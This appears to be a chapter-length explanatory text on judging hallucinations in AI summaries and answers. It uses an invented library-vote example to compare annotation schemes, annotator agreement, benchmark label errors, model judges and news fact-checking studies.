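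Next, the checker finds the passage about the same event and reads the sentences around it. If the council had voted twice, 8 to 3 might be the result of the other vote.

The third step is to compare the two versions part by part, using the division into predicate, participants and circumstances from FRANK.

| Part | Summary | Source | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicate | Voted to close | Voted to close | Yes |
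| Participants | The council, the Mill Street library | The council, the Mill Street library | Yes |
| Circumstances | 8 to 3 | 7 to 4 | No |

Finally, the checker decides whether both versions could be true at once. One vote cannot end both 7 to 4 and 8 to 3, so the summary contradicts the source.

It is easy to overlook that a claim can misreport its source without contradicting it. In one news summary that Zhang and colleagues reviewed, Barcelona were six points clear, whereas in the article the manager was six games away from winning the title. Both can be true, so by the strict definition the claim is unsupported, not contradictory, though an editor would delete it in either case.

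### Harder cases

If the source says that visits to the library fell by 45 percent, "visits fell by more than half" contradicts it. Whether "nearly halved" also contradicts it depends on how far from half "nearly" allows, and there is no agreed limit. An editor could set one in advance, for example by allowing "nearly halved" for any fall between 45 and 50 percent. The limit would be arbitrary, since it would exclude a fall of 44 percent, but it would make the phrase checkable.

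Changes in certainty are harder to classify as contradictions. According to the source, the Mill Street building will be sold once asbestos is removed. "The council has sold the building" contradicts that, but "the council will sell the building" only drops the condition. Zhang and colleagues found a similar case in which a summary stated that a city would provide a 10.4-acre parcel for housing, while the source reported only a recommendation to approve a term sheet. Anyone who compares the two can see that the summary overstates the source, but it may not contradict it, because the city might still provide the land.

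Scientific summaries can overstate their source without changing any names or numbers. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025) counts a summary as overgeneralizing if it draws a general conclusion that the original text does not. Changing the tense from "patients improved" to "patients improve" can be enough, because it turns a claim about the people in a study into one about patients in general. Participants in *Generics in science communication* (2026) judged conclusions in the past tense, or hedged with words such as "might", to be less general than the same conclusions in the plain present tense.

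When a source quotes someone, checkers can disagree about whether the source itself asserts the quoted claim. Everything the news item reports about visits and opening hours comes from Councillor Adams, so it supports "Adams said visits had fallen" better than "visits fell". Many editors would accept the second wording for attendance figures, which are easy to look up. But Adams also blamed the shorter hours for the fall in visits, while the summary states as fact that hours were cut because visits fell. If Adams, who opposed the closure, was mistaken about the cause, the article and the summary could both be true. A strict checker would therefore call the summary's claim unsupported, while a checker who treats an unchallenged quotation as the article's own account would call it a contradiction. Both would call it a contradiction if the summary had read "Adams said hours were cut because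 visits fell".

### Seeing the error and naming it

In the last two cases, checkers can agree that a sentence misrepresents the source and still disagree about the kind of error. This happened on a large scale when Pagnoni and colleagues collected the annotations for FRANK. Three crowd workers read each of the 4,942 summary sentences, decided whether it was faithful to the article, and, if it was not, chose one or more error categories.

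Kappa was 0.58 for the first decision, and on average 91 percent of annotators sided with the majority. With three annotators and two possible answers, every split has exactly one dissenter, so a dissent rate of 9 percent means the annotators split on about 27 percent of the sentences.

Pagnoni and colleagues found that annotators agreed less on the category of error, with a kappa of only 0.39. They calculated this figure on sentences that all three annotators had already judged wrong, so missed errors can't explain it. Categorizing an error is harder than noticing one because annotators must also agree on which words are wrong.

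Pagnoni and colleagues also looked at sentences where two annotators chose the same category and the third chose a different one. When the majority had marked a wrong predicate or circumstance, the third annotator often chose "out of article". As with the 10.4 acres, one reader sees a distorted version of something in the source and another sees something new. FRANK also counts modality (whether something did, will or might happen) as a circumstance.

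In about 70 percent of the disagreements over coreference errors, such as a pronoun that refers to nobody in the summary, the third annotator saw no error. The instructions had explicitly described such cases. Pagnoni and colleagues suggest that people who have just read the article supply the missing person without noticing.

### Do categories make the verdict more objective?

Pagnoni and colleagues say that splitting factuality into categories "makes the final binary decision more objective". As evidence, they cite a kappa of 0.86 between the majority of the crowd workers and an expert who labelled 201 of the sentences. They compare this with an earlier study by Falke and colleagues, in which agreement with experts was 0.65 for three crowd workers and at most 0.74 for groups of more than nine.

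The 0.86 is not comparable with the 0.58 between individual workers, because a majority vote removes mistakes that only one of the three workers made. The comparison with Falke and colleagues is fairer, but the two studies differed in many ways besides the categories. FRANK's workers completed a tutorial and had to score at least 85 percent on a qualification test. Pagnoni and colleagues also planted altered sentences among the summaries and blocked workers who caught fewer than half of them. The study can't show what the categories contributed, because it had no group of workers with the same training who judged the same sentences without them.

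Judging small units may explain some of the agreement. Pagnoni and colleagues found lower agreement when they tried ratings of whole summaries in a pilot. *LongEval* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023) compared two ways of scoring the faithfulness of long summaries, neither of which used error categories. Annotators either rated the whole summary or gave a yes-or-no verdict on each clause, with the score being the share of clauses that passed. With clause-level verdicts, the typical spread between annotators fell from 18.5 points out of 100 to 6.8 on summaries of science fiction stories, and from 11.8 to 7.3 on summaries of biomedical papers. Some of the drop is expected because random mistakes on single clauses tend to cancel out in an average, so the individual verdicts may not have become more reliable.

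*STORYSUMM* (Subbiah, Ladhak and colleagues, 2024) allows a more direct comparison. Three freelancers judged every sentence in 96 summaries of short stories as faithful or unfaithful and wrote a brief reason for each unfaithful verdict. They had no list of categories, and their kappa was 0.85. In the study by Zhu and colleagues, annotators used a list much like FRANK's, and no pair got above 0.59. The materials differ, but annotators can evidently agree closely without a list and still disagree often when they have one. A list might still help by reminding people what to look for.

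### Errors that everyone missed

The freelancers who reached 0.85 had also missed many errors. Subbiah and colleagues checked the same 96 summaries in two other ways. First, three of the researchers labelled each summary themselves. All three initially agreed on only 46 percent of the labels, and they settled the rest by discussion. Then GPT-4 proposed inconsistencies, new freelancers accepted or rejected them, and the researchers removed the accepted ones that were not real errors. Merging the results of all three methods raised the number of summaries found unfaithful from 35 to 60.

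In one missed error, a summary had a man turn the protagonist down and call her a Karen. In the story, the man's husband calls her that. The passage is clear, yet the first freelancers and the researchers had all overlooked the mistake. Subbiah and colleagues had removed stories that were too ambiguous for them to agree on, so disputes about other stories might be harder to settle.

Older data sets contain similar mistakes. Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, took 160 examples from each of four data sets in the *TRUE* collection and had several language models label them again. Two of the researchers then examined the examples on which the models disagreed with the published label, without seeing either verdict. They concluded that between 6 and 21 percent of the published labels were wrong, depending on the data set. Their agreement, measured by kappa,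 was 0.49 at first and 0.85 after they discussed their differences. They did not examine examples on which the models agreed with the published label, so they would have missed any mistakes the two shared.

Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, repeated the exercise with GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash on two collections of news summaries. Two of the researchers acted as adjudicators. Where both models disagreed with the published label, the adjudicators ultimately sided with the models in 15 of 21 cases in one collection and 55 of 63 in the other, SummEval. These figures probably overstate how often the models were right, because the adjudicators read the models' reasons before deciding.

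### Do annotators average?

Zhang and colleagues suspected that annotators make such mistakes because they accept a summary when most of it is right, a tendency they named averaging bias. Under the usual strict rule, a single unfaithful sentence makes the whole summary unfaithful, so a summary's score is the minimum of its sentence scores. If one sentence out of three is wrong, the minimum is 0 but the average is 0.67, and an annotator who goes by the overall impression may accept the summary.

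Testing this required a verdict on every sentence, which most of the benchmarks did not provide, so five openly available models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, judged each sentence in four benchmarks. For each judge, the minimum and the average of its verdicts on each text were then correlated with the published label. The average correlated better for all five judges on AggreFact-Other and HaluEval, and for three of the five on AggreFact-CNN and DiverSumm. With the largest judge, the correlations on HaluEval were 0.47 for the average and 0.39 for the minimum, while on DiverSumm they were almost equal, at 0.41 and 0.40.

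They also looked for individual mistakes. They called a summary suspicious if it was labeled "faithful" but all five judges flagged at least one sentence in it. An annotator from the research team then reviewed the flagged sentences in up to 25 suspicious summaries per benchmark.

| Benchmark | Share of "faithful" summaries that were suspicious | Flagged sentences confirmed as unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
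| AggreFact-CNN | 2% | 10 of 13 (77%) |
| AggreFact-Other | 40% | 22 of 28 (79%) |
| DiverSumm | 7% | 5 of 10 (50%) |
| HaluEval | 14% | 24 of 27 (89%) |

Of the 17 sentences that the reviewer did not confirm, 11 were unclear and only 6 were faithful. The published labels therefore miss some errors, but the number can't be determined from this review. If even one judge missed an error, the reviewer might never have seen it, and the reviewer knew that the judges had flagged the sentences awaiting a verdict. Some of the confirmed errors are also not what most people would call factual errors. At least three of the five in DiverSumm were boilerplate, such as a notice that a report would be updated as events warranted.

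The correlations are weaker evidence because a model judge makes mistakes, and one false alarm lowers the minimum to 0 but barely changes the average. With enough of these errors, the average would correlate better even if every annotator had followed the strict rule. To address this objection, Zhang and colleagues calculated how often a judge could be wrong on each benchmark before the test became misleading, then labelled the sentences of 100 summaries by hand to estimate how often the judges actually were wrong.

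The limit was 17.5 percent for AggreFact-CNN and 32.2 percent for AggreFact-Other, and the other two benchmarks had no limit. The estimated error rates ranged from 10 to 29 percent, and all were below the limit for their benchmark. Zhang and colleagues write that the confidence intervals were below it too, but in their detailed figures all five intervals for AggreFact-CNN extend past 17.5 percent, to between 22 and 26 percent. On AggreFact-Other, more than half of the hand-labelled sentences were fragments or unclear, which left only 28 for the estimate. The calculation also assumes that a judge is equally likely to be wrong about good and bad sentences and that its mistakes are independent of one another, which may not be true of real judges.

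A bigger problem is that averaging requires an annotator to form one impression of a whole text, and many of these labels were not produced that way. Nobody annotated the HaluEval summaries. HaluEval assumed that the reference summaries published with the news articles were faithful, and used ChatGPT to write unfaithful versions. In AggreFact-CNN, 618 of the 1,017 summaries come from data sets whose annotators marked individual errors or judged single sentences, and later researchers converted those marks into one label per summary.

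Missed errors could also produce labels that look like averages. Suppose an annotator follows the strict rule but has a 50% chance of missing each faulty sentence. A summary with one faulty sentence would pass half the time and a summary with three would pass one time in eight, so the labels would follow the proportion of good sentences.

Zhang and colleagues repeated the test on two data sets in which people had labelled individual sentences. They compared those labels with the judges' verdicts on the claims within each sentence, and the average again correlated better for every judge. This result could also be explained by people missing errors. Zhang and colleagues then reviewed 20 of the sentences that people had labelled faithful but in which all five judges had flagged the same claim, and confirmed an error in 9. One of the 9 referred to Resolution 20-0386, where the source has Resolution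 21-0386.

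## Claims the source neither supports nor contradicts

The charge that a claim is missing from the source is easier to refute than to confirm. One supporting passage refutes it, but confirming it requires reading the whole source and finding no support for the claim. People give up too early when the source is long, as the crowd workers who checked the hotel blurbs apparently did.

Suppose the summary of the three-sentence Mill Street news item had added that asbestos is dangerous. The item doesn't mention any danger, but a reader who knows why builders remove asbestos might think the point was already implied. Another reader would call it an addition. Both could read the whole item and still disagree about how much background knowledge a summary may use.

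In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) describe a real case in which the verdict on a news summary depended on whether "Red Devils" and "United" were the same football club. A model took both to mean Manchester United and accepted the summary, but an annotator who had never heard the nickname might well reject it.

Seo and colleagues found ambiguous claims while looking for wrong labels in 1,749 claims from 14 fact-checking data sets. Four models rechecked every claim. The researchers then inspected the 344 claims on which at least one model had rejected the published label and three other models, acting as judges, had found no fault with its reasoning. Of these, 117 had the wrong label, 68 were mistakes by the model, and 159 were ambiguous. The ambiguous claims made up 9.1 percent of the whole collection, but this is a poor estimate of their share in the original data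 sets, because the researchers had already used a model to discard about 42 percent of the candidate claims as unclear or impossible to verify. They also didn't inspect claims on which the models accepted the published label.

Missing background knowledge was the main problem in 20 percent of the ambiguous claims. In 38 percent, the document was incomplete or indirect, for example because it did not give the full name that appeared in the claim. Another 30 percent could reasonably be read in more than one way, and 10 percent depended on how precise a number had to be.

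These claims affected comparisons between detectors. MiniCheck, a small model trained for fact-checking, ranked second on the original labels but fell to fifth after Seo and colleagues corrected the wrong labels and removed the ambiguous claims. o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the two highest scorers on the cleaned data, agreed on 85 percent of the clear claims and 69 percent of the ambiguous ones.

### Two bodies of knowledge

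Annotators could record when a summary uses background knowledge instead of deciding how much it may use. In *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025) give this case its own label in VeriGray, a data set of annotated summaries. Their definitions use D for the source document, E for outside knowledge, and s for a sentence of the summary. D ⊨ s means that s must be true if D is true, ¬s is the denial of s, and E ∪ D is the document and outside knowledge combined.

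| Class | Definition | In words | Mill Street example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicitly supported | D ⊨ s, and every event, relation or state in s has an equivalent in D | The source states it | Councillors voted 7 to 4 for closure. |
| Implicitly supported | D ⊨ s, but s is not explicitly supported | It follows from the source | Closure won by three votes. |
| Contradicting | D ⊨ ¬s | The source rules it out | The council voted 8 to 3. |
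| Out-dependent | D ⊭ s, but E ∪ D ⊨ s | It follows only with outside knowledge | Asbestos can cause cancer. |
| Fabricated | D ⊭ s, D ⊭ ¬s and E ∪ D ⊭ s | Neither the source nor outside knowledge supports it | Every country bans asbestos. |

A sixth label, ambiguous, applies when a sentence has several readings that belong in different classes. Sentences that make no factual claim, such as an offer to tell the reader more, get their own label.

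In the leading example of an out-dependent claim, the source is an article about the golfer Jack Nicklaus. According to the article, he became the youngest person to wear a green jacket in 1963 and got his sixth in 1986. According to the summary, he won the Masters Tournament six times. The passage about the jackets doesn't connect them with the Masters, so D alone does not imply the claim. An annotator who looks up the golf club that hosts the tournament learns that a green jacket stands for a Masters win. Together with that fact from E, D implies that he won six times.

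The Mill Street summary claims that asbestos is banned worldwide. The source mentions asbestos in one building but doesn't discuss the law, so it neither implies nor excludes such a ban. Outside knowledge doesn't support the claim either, because some countries still permit asbestos, so it is fabricated. If the summary had said that many countries ban asbestos, the claim would have been out-dependent, although nothing in the source supports or contradicts that either. An annotator has to check the claim against outside knowledge to choose between the two labels.

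A claim can count as out-dependent even if it doesn't rely on the source. Nicklaus's six wins follow from the article and the outside fact together, but "many countries ban asbestos" follows from outside knowledge alone. Both are out-dependent, because anything that follows from outside knowledge also follows from outside knowledge combined with the source. By the same reasoning, the boiling point of water would be out-dependent in a summary about a library. An editor would probably want to distinguish a summary that interprets its source from one that just adds general knowledge.

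Some claims contradict the source only when combined with background knowledge, and the definitions have no class for them. If an article reports that the Red Devils lost and the summary says Manchester United won, only a reader who knows the nickname can see the conflict. The article alone does not rule the claim out, so the claim would be labeled "fabricated".

Ding and colleagues assume that D and E never contradict each other. They need this assumption because in classical logic everything follows from a contradiction. If the newspaper had misreported the council's vote, every sentence would follow from E ∪ D, and none could count as fabricated. Annotators wouldn't reason like that, but the definitions don't cover cases where the source is wrong.

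### How often the new label applies

VeriGray contains 412 summaries with 2,044 sentences. Its sources come from FaithBench, an earlier collection. Ding and colleagues kept many of FaithBench's summaries, discarded the labels, and added new summaries by GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-8B. Two graduate students who had published research on trustworthy AI annotated the summaries. To call a sentence out-dependent, they had to cite a reliable web page that supplied the missing knowledge.

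About 74 percent of the sentences were faithful, 61 percent explicitly and 13 percent implicitly. About 15 percent were unfaithful, mostly fabrications rather than contradictions. Another 9 percent were out-dependent, and under 1 percent were ambiguous.

For some models, the borderline sentences outnumbered the clear errors. In GPT-5's summaries, 6 percent of sentences were unfaithful, while 16 percent were out-dependent or ambiguous. From the same annotations, a strict evaluator could report an error rate of 22 percent and a lenient one 6 percent. The models are no longer current, and the rates would not carry over to ordinary articles. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) reports that FaithBench's articles were selected because automatic detectors often disagreed about their summaries.

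A second annotator reviewed each label, and five models looked for mistakes among the sentences that were neither out-dependent nor ambiguous. Ding and colleagues also thank a colleague for correcting dozens of errors. But reviewing existing labels doesn't show that two people working separately would assign the same classes.

### Benign and questionable

FaithBench has labels for borderline cases. Its annotators marked a passage "unwanted" if it contradicted the article or lacked support, "benign" if the article lacked the information but world knowledge supported it, and "questionable" if the classification was unclear.

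Ding and colleagues object that these definitions are too subjective to apply consistently. The full definitions call an addition benign if a reader finds it "acceptable or welcomed", and questionable if "classification may differ depending on whom you ask". The objection seems right. "Benign" combines two questions, whether the claim is true and whether the reader is glad to have it, and the answers can easily differ. "Questionable" requires an annotator to predict whether other people would disagree with each other, instead of asking them, which is the usual way to find out.

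As evidence, they present four sentences that they labelled differently from the FaithBench annotators.

| The summary | The source | FaithBench annotators | Ding and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Booker Prize shortlist is from 2014 | This is the prize's 46th year | All accepted it as consistent | Out-dependent |
| A factory's last explosion was in July 2013 | There was "another explosion" in July 2013 | Two of three chose questionable | Out-dependent |
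| A golfer tied a record with two holes-in-one | Five holes-in-one on one day equalled the record | One of four chose benign, two questionable | Fabricated |
| Turkey says a jet ignored warnings to leave Syrian airspace | Turkey says it ignored warnings to leave "its airspace" | All chose unwanted | Ambiguous |

The corrections to the Booker and golf sentences are convincing. A reader can't infer 2014 from "46th year" without knowing when the prize began. In the golf article, the record is for the whole day's play, so the summary is wrong. Most of the annotators had put this checkable error in a category meant for unclear or harmless ones.

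The other two cases are weaker. A claim is out-dependent only if outside knowledge confirms it. The factory claim doesn't qualify just because we need outside knowledge to find out whether the factory exploded again. If it did, the claim is fabricated. In the jet case, the natural reading is that Turkey wanted the jet out of Turkish airspace, which makes the summary wrong. The FaithBench annotators who unanimously rejected that sentence were probably right.

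Four chosen examples can't establish how common such mistakes are in FaithBench, but they show that people can still disagree about individual sentences under stricter definitions.

### Where the dispute goes

The out-dependent label removes one source of disagreement among annotators. They still decide whether a summary relies on background knowledge, but they no longer have to decide whether that is allowed. Whoever reports an error rate must first decide that, but can do so once for the whole data set.

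Other disagreements are about what E includes. Ding and colleagues exclude knowledge of language from outside knowledge, because readers need it to understand any document at all. But vocabulary and facts overlap. Seo and colleagues treat the fact that H₂O stands for water as background knowledge that an annotator might lack, yet a dictionary would list it as a meaning. Similarly, a golf writer might say that "green jacket" is another name for a Masters title. If so, the article about Nicklaus implies his six wins without outside knowledge, and the leading example of an out-dependent claim becomes an implicitly supported one.

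Common sense also blurs the boundary. One VeriGray source reports that the city of Eugene will host the 2021 athletics world championships without having had to bid, and that the 2007 championships, held in Osaka, "was also awarded without a bidding process". The summary adds that Eugene's case is not the first. Ding and colleagues label this implicitly supported. The inference needs the extra premise that organizers choose a host before the event takes place. Readers would accept that premise, but it is a fact about the world rather than about English. A strict annotator could therefore call the sentence out-dependent, though applying that standard throughout would leave very few implicitly supported sentences.

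Outside knowledge also changes over time. Ramprasad, Krishna and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Factuality of Zero-shot Summarizers Across Varied Domains*, had pairs of linguists, lawyers and doctors assess summaries by two now-outdated models. They classified additions as false, true, or once true, such as naming a former president as the current one. VeriGray has no class for outdated claims. If an old article mentions "the president" and a summary names whoever held office at the time, an annotator has to decide whether E means what is known today or what was known when the article appeared.

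Moving the dispute still helps, because people now disagree about one identifiable fact. The VeriGray annotators saved the pages they relied on, so a critic can see that a label depends on the link between green jackets and the Masters. A golf magazine could include that link in a list of things its readers know, while a general encyclopedia could leave it out. Either choice would be a convention that annotators could apply consistently, like a fixed limit for "nearly halved".

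Ding and colleagues set one such convention for quotations. They treat what a named speaker says as reliable, so the summary may state it as fact. If the speaker is anonymous, the summary must convey the uncertainty. Under this rule, the Mill Street summary may say that visits fell without mentioning Councillor Adams, but its claim that hours were cut because visits fell becomes a contradiction.

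### Sentences with two readings

Extra knowledge about the world doesn't help when people disagree about what a sentence means. One VeriGray article describes a chemical plant planned for the Chinese city of Xiamen. An angry backlash in 2007 led the local government to move it elsewhere. According to the summary, the plant "was relocated from Xiamen due to pollution concerns and protests in 2007". If "in 2007" gives the date of the protests, the article explicitly supports the sentence. If it gives the date of the move, the sentence is fabricated, because the article doesn't include that date. Ding and colleagues keep both labels for the sentence.

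In this case an annotator can reasonably refuse to choose. Rewording the phrase as "after protests in 2007 over pollution" would remove the second reading, and this fix is uncontroversial. People who disagree about whether the original sentence is unfaithful might easily agree that it is badly written.

Ambiguous sentences are rare in VeriGray, with fewer than about 20 in the whole data set. In the collection that Seo and colleagues examined, unclear or vague wording was the main problem in about 47 of the 1,749 claims, or 2.7 percent. Both counts are probably too low, because people usually settle on one reading without noticing another, and an annotator who does this will record an ambiguous sentence as clear.

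### Detectors and background knowledge

Ding and colleagues ran two tests of detectors on VeriGray. In the pass-or-fail test, they removed the out-dependent and ambiguous sentences and measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faithful sentences a detector accepts and the share of unfaithful ones it rejects. Guessing would score 50 percent. GPT-5, given only the definitions and the texts, scored 82.5 percent, and four smaller models trained to detect hallucinations scored between 53 and 66 percent.

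They also asked the general-purpose models to choose among all the classes. Every model missed most of the ambiguous and out-dependent sentences. GPT-5 usually mistook out-dependent sentences for supported ones, even when it could search the web pages that the annotators had saved. Searching made its out-dependent labels more accurate but did not help it find more out-dependent sentences. Ding and colleagues suspect that the models use background knowledge without distinguishing it from the source text. If so, the models make the same mistake as the FRANK annotators who overlooked missing antecedents.

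The finer classes could still reduce the number of sentences a human has to check. When Ding and colleagues accepted only the sentences that GPT-5 with search labelled "explicitly supported", more than 60 percent of sentences passed, and fewer than 4 percent of those were hallucinations.

### Unfaithful and false

An out-dependent claim can be true, so lack of support is a different fault from falsehood. In *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs*, Perez (2026) has models answer questions about a neighbourhood after receiving a brief with figures for population, buildings and streets. Perez labels each claim by whether it comes from the brief or from the model's training, and separately by whether it is correct. Correctness labels alone would not distinguish a model that used the brief from one that ignored it and produced the right answer from training.

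For Mill Street, suppose the newspaper made a mistake and the council really voted 8 to 3.

| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Supported by the news item | The council voted to close the library. | The vote was 7 to 4. |
| Not supported by it | The vote was 8 to 3. | Every country bans asbestos. |

A summary can therefore be unfaithful to its source because it is factually correct. An evaluator checking only whether the model followed its source should still reject "8 to 3", even though the score is useful to a reader who wants to know what happened. Qi, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs’ Assessment of Mixed-Context Hallucination Through the Lens of Summarization*, argue that real hallucinations often involve both faithfulness to the source and factual accuracy, and that earlier studies tested models on only one at a time.

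In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) write the two standards as formulas for short answers to general knowledge questions. Here *a* is the model's answer, *R* is the reference answer supplied with the question, and *c* is any one claim in *a*. The result is 1 if the answer counts as a hallucination and 0 if it doesn't.

y_faith(a, R) = 1[∃c ∈ claims(a): R ⊭ c]

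y_fact(a, R) = 1[∃c ∈ claims(a): R ⊨ ¬c ∨ (verifiable(c) ∧ ¬true(c))]

By the faithfulness formula, an answer is a hallucination if the reference fails to support at least one of its claims. By the factual-correctness formula, at least one claim must contradict the reference, or be specific enough to verify and turn out to be false. If the question asks for the capital of France and the reference is "Paris", the formulas give these results:

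| Answer | y_faith | y_fact |
|---|---|---|
| Paris | 0 | 0 |
| Lyon | 1 | 1 |
| Paris, founded in 1887 | 1 | 1 |
| Paris, which lies on the Seine | 1 | 0 |

They differ only on the last answer, which is correct and adds a true detail that the reference lacks. A one-word reference supports almost nothing, so nearly any informative answer counts as a hallucination under the faithfulness formula.

The factual-correctness formula still depends on the reference being right. If a reference gave the Mill Street vote as 7 to 4 and the true count was 8 to 3, "8 to 3" would fail because it contradicts the reference. "7 to 4" should also fail because it is false, but in practice it would pass, since the annotators looked further only when the reference didn't settle a claim.

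### One judge, two standards

To find out how much the choice of standard matters, Valjakka and colleagues had three small models each answer the same 300 questions, drawn from three existing collections. One annotator labelled all 900 answers for factual correctness, using the reference first and public sources such as Wikipedia when necessary. A second annotator independently labelled 300 of the answers and agreed on 271 (kappa 0.81). This agreement is higher than most of the figures for summaries, but the answers were short and came with a reference.

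Model judges then labelled the same answers under different instructions. The faithfulness prompt defined a hallucination as any claim that the reference does not support, and it prohibited outside knowledge. The factual-correctness prompt distinguished claims absent from the reference from claims that contradict it, and allowed correct extra details. On the 300 answers written by Llama-3-8B, the kappa between GPT-5.4 and the human annotator was 0.31 with the faithfulness prompt and 0.78 with the factual-correctness prompt. With the faithfulness prompt, GPT-5.4 flagged 110 answers that the annotator had accepted and missed only one that the annotator had rejected. With the factual-correctness prompt, it flagged 20 that the annotator had accepted and missed 13 that the annotator had rejected.

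GPT-5.4's low score doesn't mean that it judged badly, because its prompt told it to flag unsupported claims and the human labels followed a different rule. Claude Opus 4.7 scored much higher with the faithfulness prompt, with a kappa of 0.71 on the same answers, but a judge that followed the prompt exactly should have flagged every true detail that wasn't in the source. Its high score may mean that it applied a looser standard than the prompt's. Valjakka and colleagues can't confirm this, because they collected no human labels for faithfulness.

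The factual-correctness prompt was also longer and included a decision tree, and these differences alone might have helped. A test of this with GPT-5-mini used a short and a structured version of each prompt on all 900 answers.

| Kappa with the human annotator | Short prompt | Structured prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 0.41 | 0.31 |
| Factual correctness | 0.71 | 0.74 |

Changing the standard greatly affected agreement, whatever the format. Adding structure had little effect on agreement for the factual-correctness prompt and lowered it for the faithfulness prompt, presumably because GPT-5-mini then applied the wrong standard more thoroughly.

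In another test, the answers were judged for faithfulness again after the extra details were removed. The share of acceptable answers flagged as hallucinations fell from 53 to 23 percent. True additions therefore account for more than half of the false alarms, but not all.

These answers were short, and a judge has many more claims to get wrong in a paragraph. Even with the factual-correctness prompt, the three best judges disagreed with the annotator on 4 to 5 percent of answers of up to 32 tokens (words or word fragments) and on 18 to 19 percent of complete answers of at least 96 tokens.

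## False claims about the world and faulty citations

When nobody has supplied a source, a checker has to find the evidence before comparing a claim with it. Suppose a reader asks a chatbot why old libraries are hard to sell and gets this invented answer:

> Many of them contain asbestos, which is now banned in about 70 countries. Removing it is very expensive, though it is harmless if left undisturbed. The council turned down three private offers for the Mill Street library last year.

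The checker must select the checkable claims, rewrite each one to make sense on its own, find and weigh evidence, and rule the claim true, false or undecided. Two older automatic methods follow roughly this procedure. FActScore, from 2023, used a model to split biographies into short facts and reported the share that Wikipedia supported. SAFE, introduced by Google DeepMind researchers in 2024, also rewrote each fact to stand alone and searched Google for evidence. Its ratings matched those of crowd workers on 72 percent of facts. When the researchers re-examined 100 of the disagreements, they judged SAFE correct in 76.

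*Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan et al., 2026) describes a narrower measure, citation recall, as the standard for evaluating research agents, which search the web and write long cited reports. Citation recall is the share of claims that their cited sources support. Evaluators don't have to search for evidence because they accept whatever page the model cites, so a report that faithfully repeats bad pages can get a perfect score.

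### From sentence to verdict

The statement that removal "costs a fortune" is hard to classify as a checkable claim because it names no sum. One checker may drop it as an opinion, while another may look up typical prices and accept it. Error rates are usually the share of checked claims that are wrong, so the two checkers can report different rates for the same paragraph even if they agree on every fact.

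AI answers to news questions contain many such phrases. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a large study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public broadcasters, gives the example of ChatGPT's statement that Marine Le Pen's situation "represents a turning point in French politics". The report criticizes the statement's authoritative tone. A checker can object to little else, since no evidence would show the statement to be false.

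Rewriting a claim to stand alone means replacing pronouns with the nouns they refer to, such as "it" with "asbestos", and replacing words like "now" with a date. The date matters because some facts change. In May 2025, ChatGPT answered a question from the Finnish broadcaster Yle by naming Francis as the current pope, though he had died in April. That answer had been true for twelve years, so a checker would need to know when ChatGPT wrote it to judge whether it was correct.

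Removing a claim from its context can also hide an error. The broadcasters asked why NASA astronauts were stuck in space, after two of them had spent nine months on the International Space Station instead of eight days. In one answer, Gemini called this a misconception and said that no astronauts were "currently stranded". The two were back on Earth by then, so the sentence was true in isolation but misleading as a reply to the question.

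The evidence needed to check a claim may not exist, or the checker may not be able to get it. If the council received its private offers in confidence, an outsider can't check the claim about them. An earthquake's death toll is also hard to check at first, because counts change as rescuers work. "How many people died in the Myanmar earthquake?" was among the questions that assistants handled worst, and Yle's analysts noted that assistants often combine articles published at different times. A checker can make the same mistake by judging an answer against a count published after it.

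Some evidence is available only to certain checkers. The study traced one claim about Elon Musk from Gemini's answer to a Wikipedia page, then to unnamed "media outlets", and then to a paywalled article in *Le Monde*. The report calls this a dead end, but a subscriber could have continued checking.

Weighing the evidence is hard when good sources conflict. Lists of countries that ban asbestos differ partly because some include bans with exemptions and others don't. Stating which bans count would settle that disagreement. In other conflicts, a checker has to choose one source over another. ChatGPT quoted Justin Trudeau as calling the American tariffs a "stupid trade war". Several news outlets had reported roughly that, but according to Radio-Canada his words were "It's a very stupid thing to do". Checkers would generally trust a recording over press reports, so this conflict can be settled.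 However, a checker who stopped at the first few search results would have accepted the quotation.

Only a specialist can check the claim that undisturbed asbestos is harmless. Official guidance often allows asbestos in good condition to stay in place, but a lay reader can't judge whether a low risk justifies the word "harmless". Occupational physicians might well agree that it doesn't.

### Undecided claims

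FActScore and SAFE label a claim "not supported" both when it is false and when the evidence doesn't cover it. A claim about the private offers would therefore get the same label as a wrong death toll. The EBU and BBC let their journalists answer "don't know", which at least separates claims the evidence doesn't cover from false ones.

A claim can also remain undecided because evidence is missing or because people define its terms differently. The exact number of people who died in Myanmar may never be known, though more evidence could settle it. More evidence probably wouldn't settle whether Viktor Orbán is a dictator, because two people who know everything about his government can still disagree about what makes someone a dictator.

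An evaluator who can't tell whether a claim is true can sometimes still fault it for lacking evidence. A BBC journalist criticized a Gemini answer for offering an explanation where a good reporter would have written "we don't know". Similarly, if a council's negotiations are secret, a chatbot has no basis for reporting that there were three offers, even if there were. Deciding whether the available evidence justifies a claim is often easier than deciding whether the claim is true.

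### Short answers with a verified reference

Researchers can remove most of these difficulties before anyone annotates an answer. *Halluscoring 2026* (Alansari, Bouchekif and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest for systems that detect false answers to Arabic questions. For one of the contest's two data sets, two annotators compared the answers of 17 models with verified references and supporting evidence. Their agreement (kappa) was between 0.94 and 0.98 for every model, far above the figures for summaries.

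The choice of questions helps explain this agreement. Alansari and Luqman (2026), in *HalluScore*, started with 1,500 questions and discarded those that were ambiguous, asked for an opinion, had weakly supported answers, or got conflicting answers from reliable sources. They also dropped the whole law category because legal facts vary by country. Nearly the same problems prevent a checker from verifying open claims. The study doesn't show how much of the agreement comes from this filtering and how much from short answers or the references.

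They then tested the models on the remaining questions and kept only those that at least three models got wrong, which reduced 1,153 questions to 327. They later wrote 500 more in a similar style. The questions are hard for models to answer, but people can easily mark the answers, so a high error rate does not mean the errors are hard to judge.

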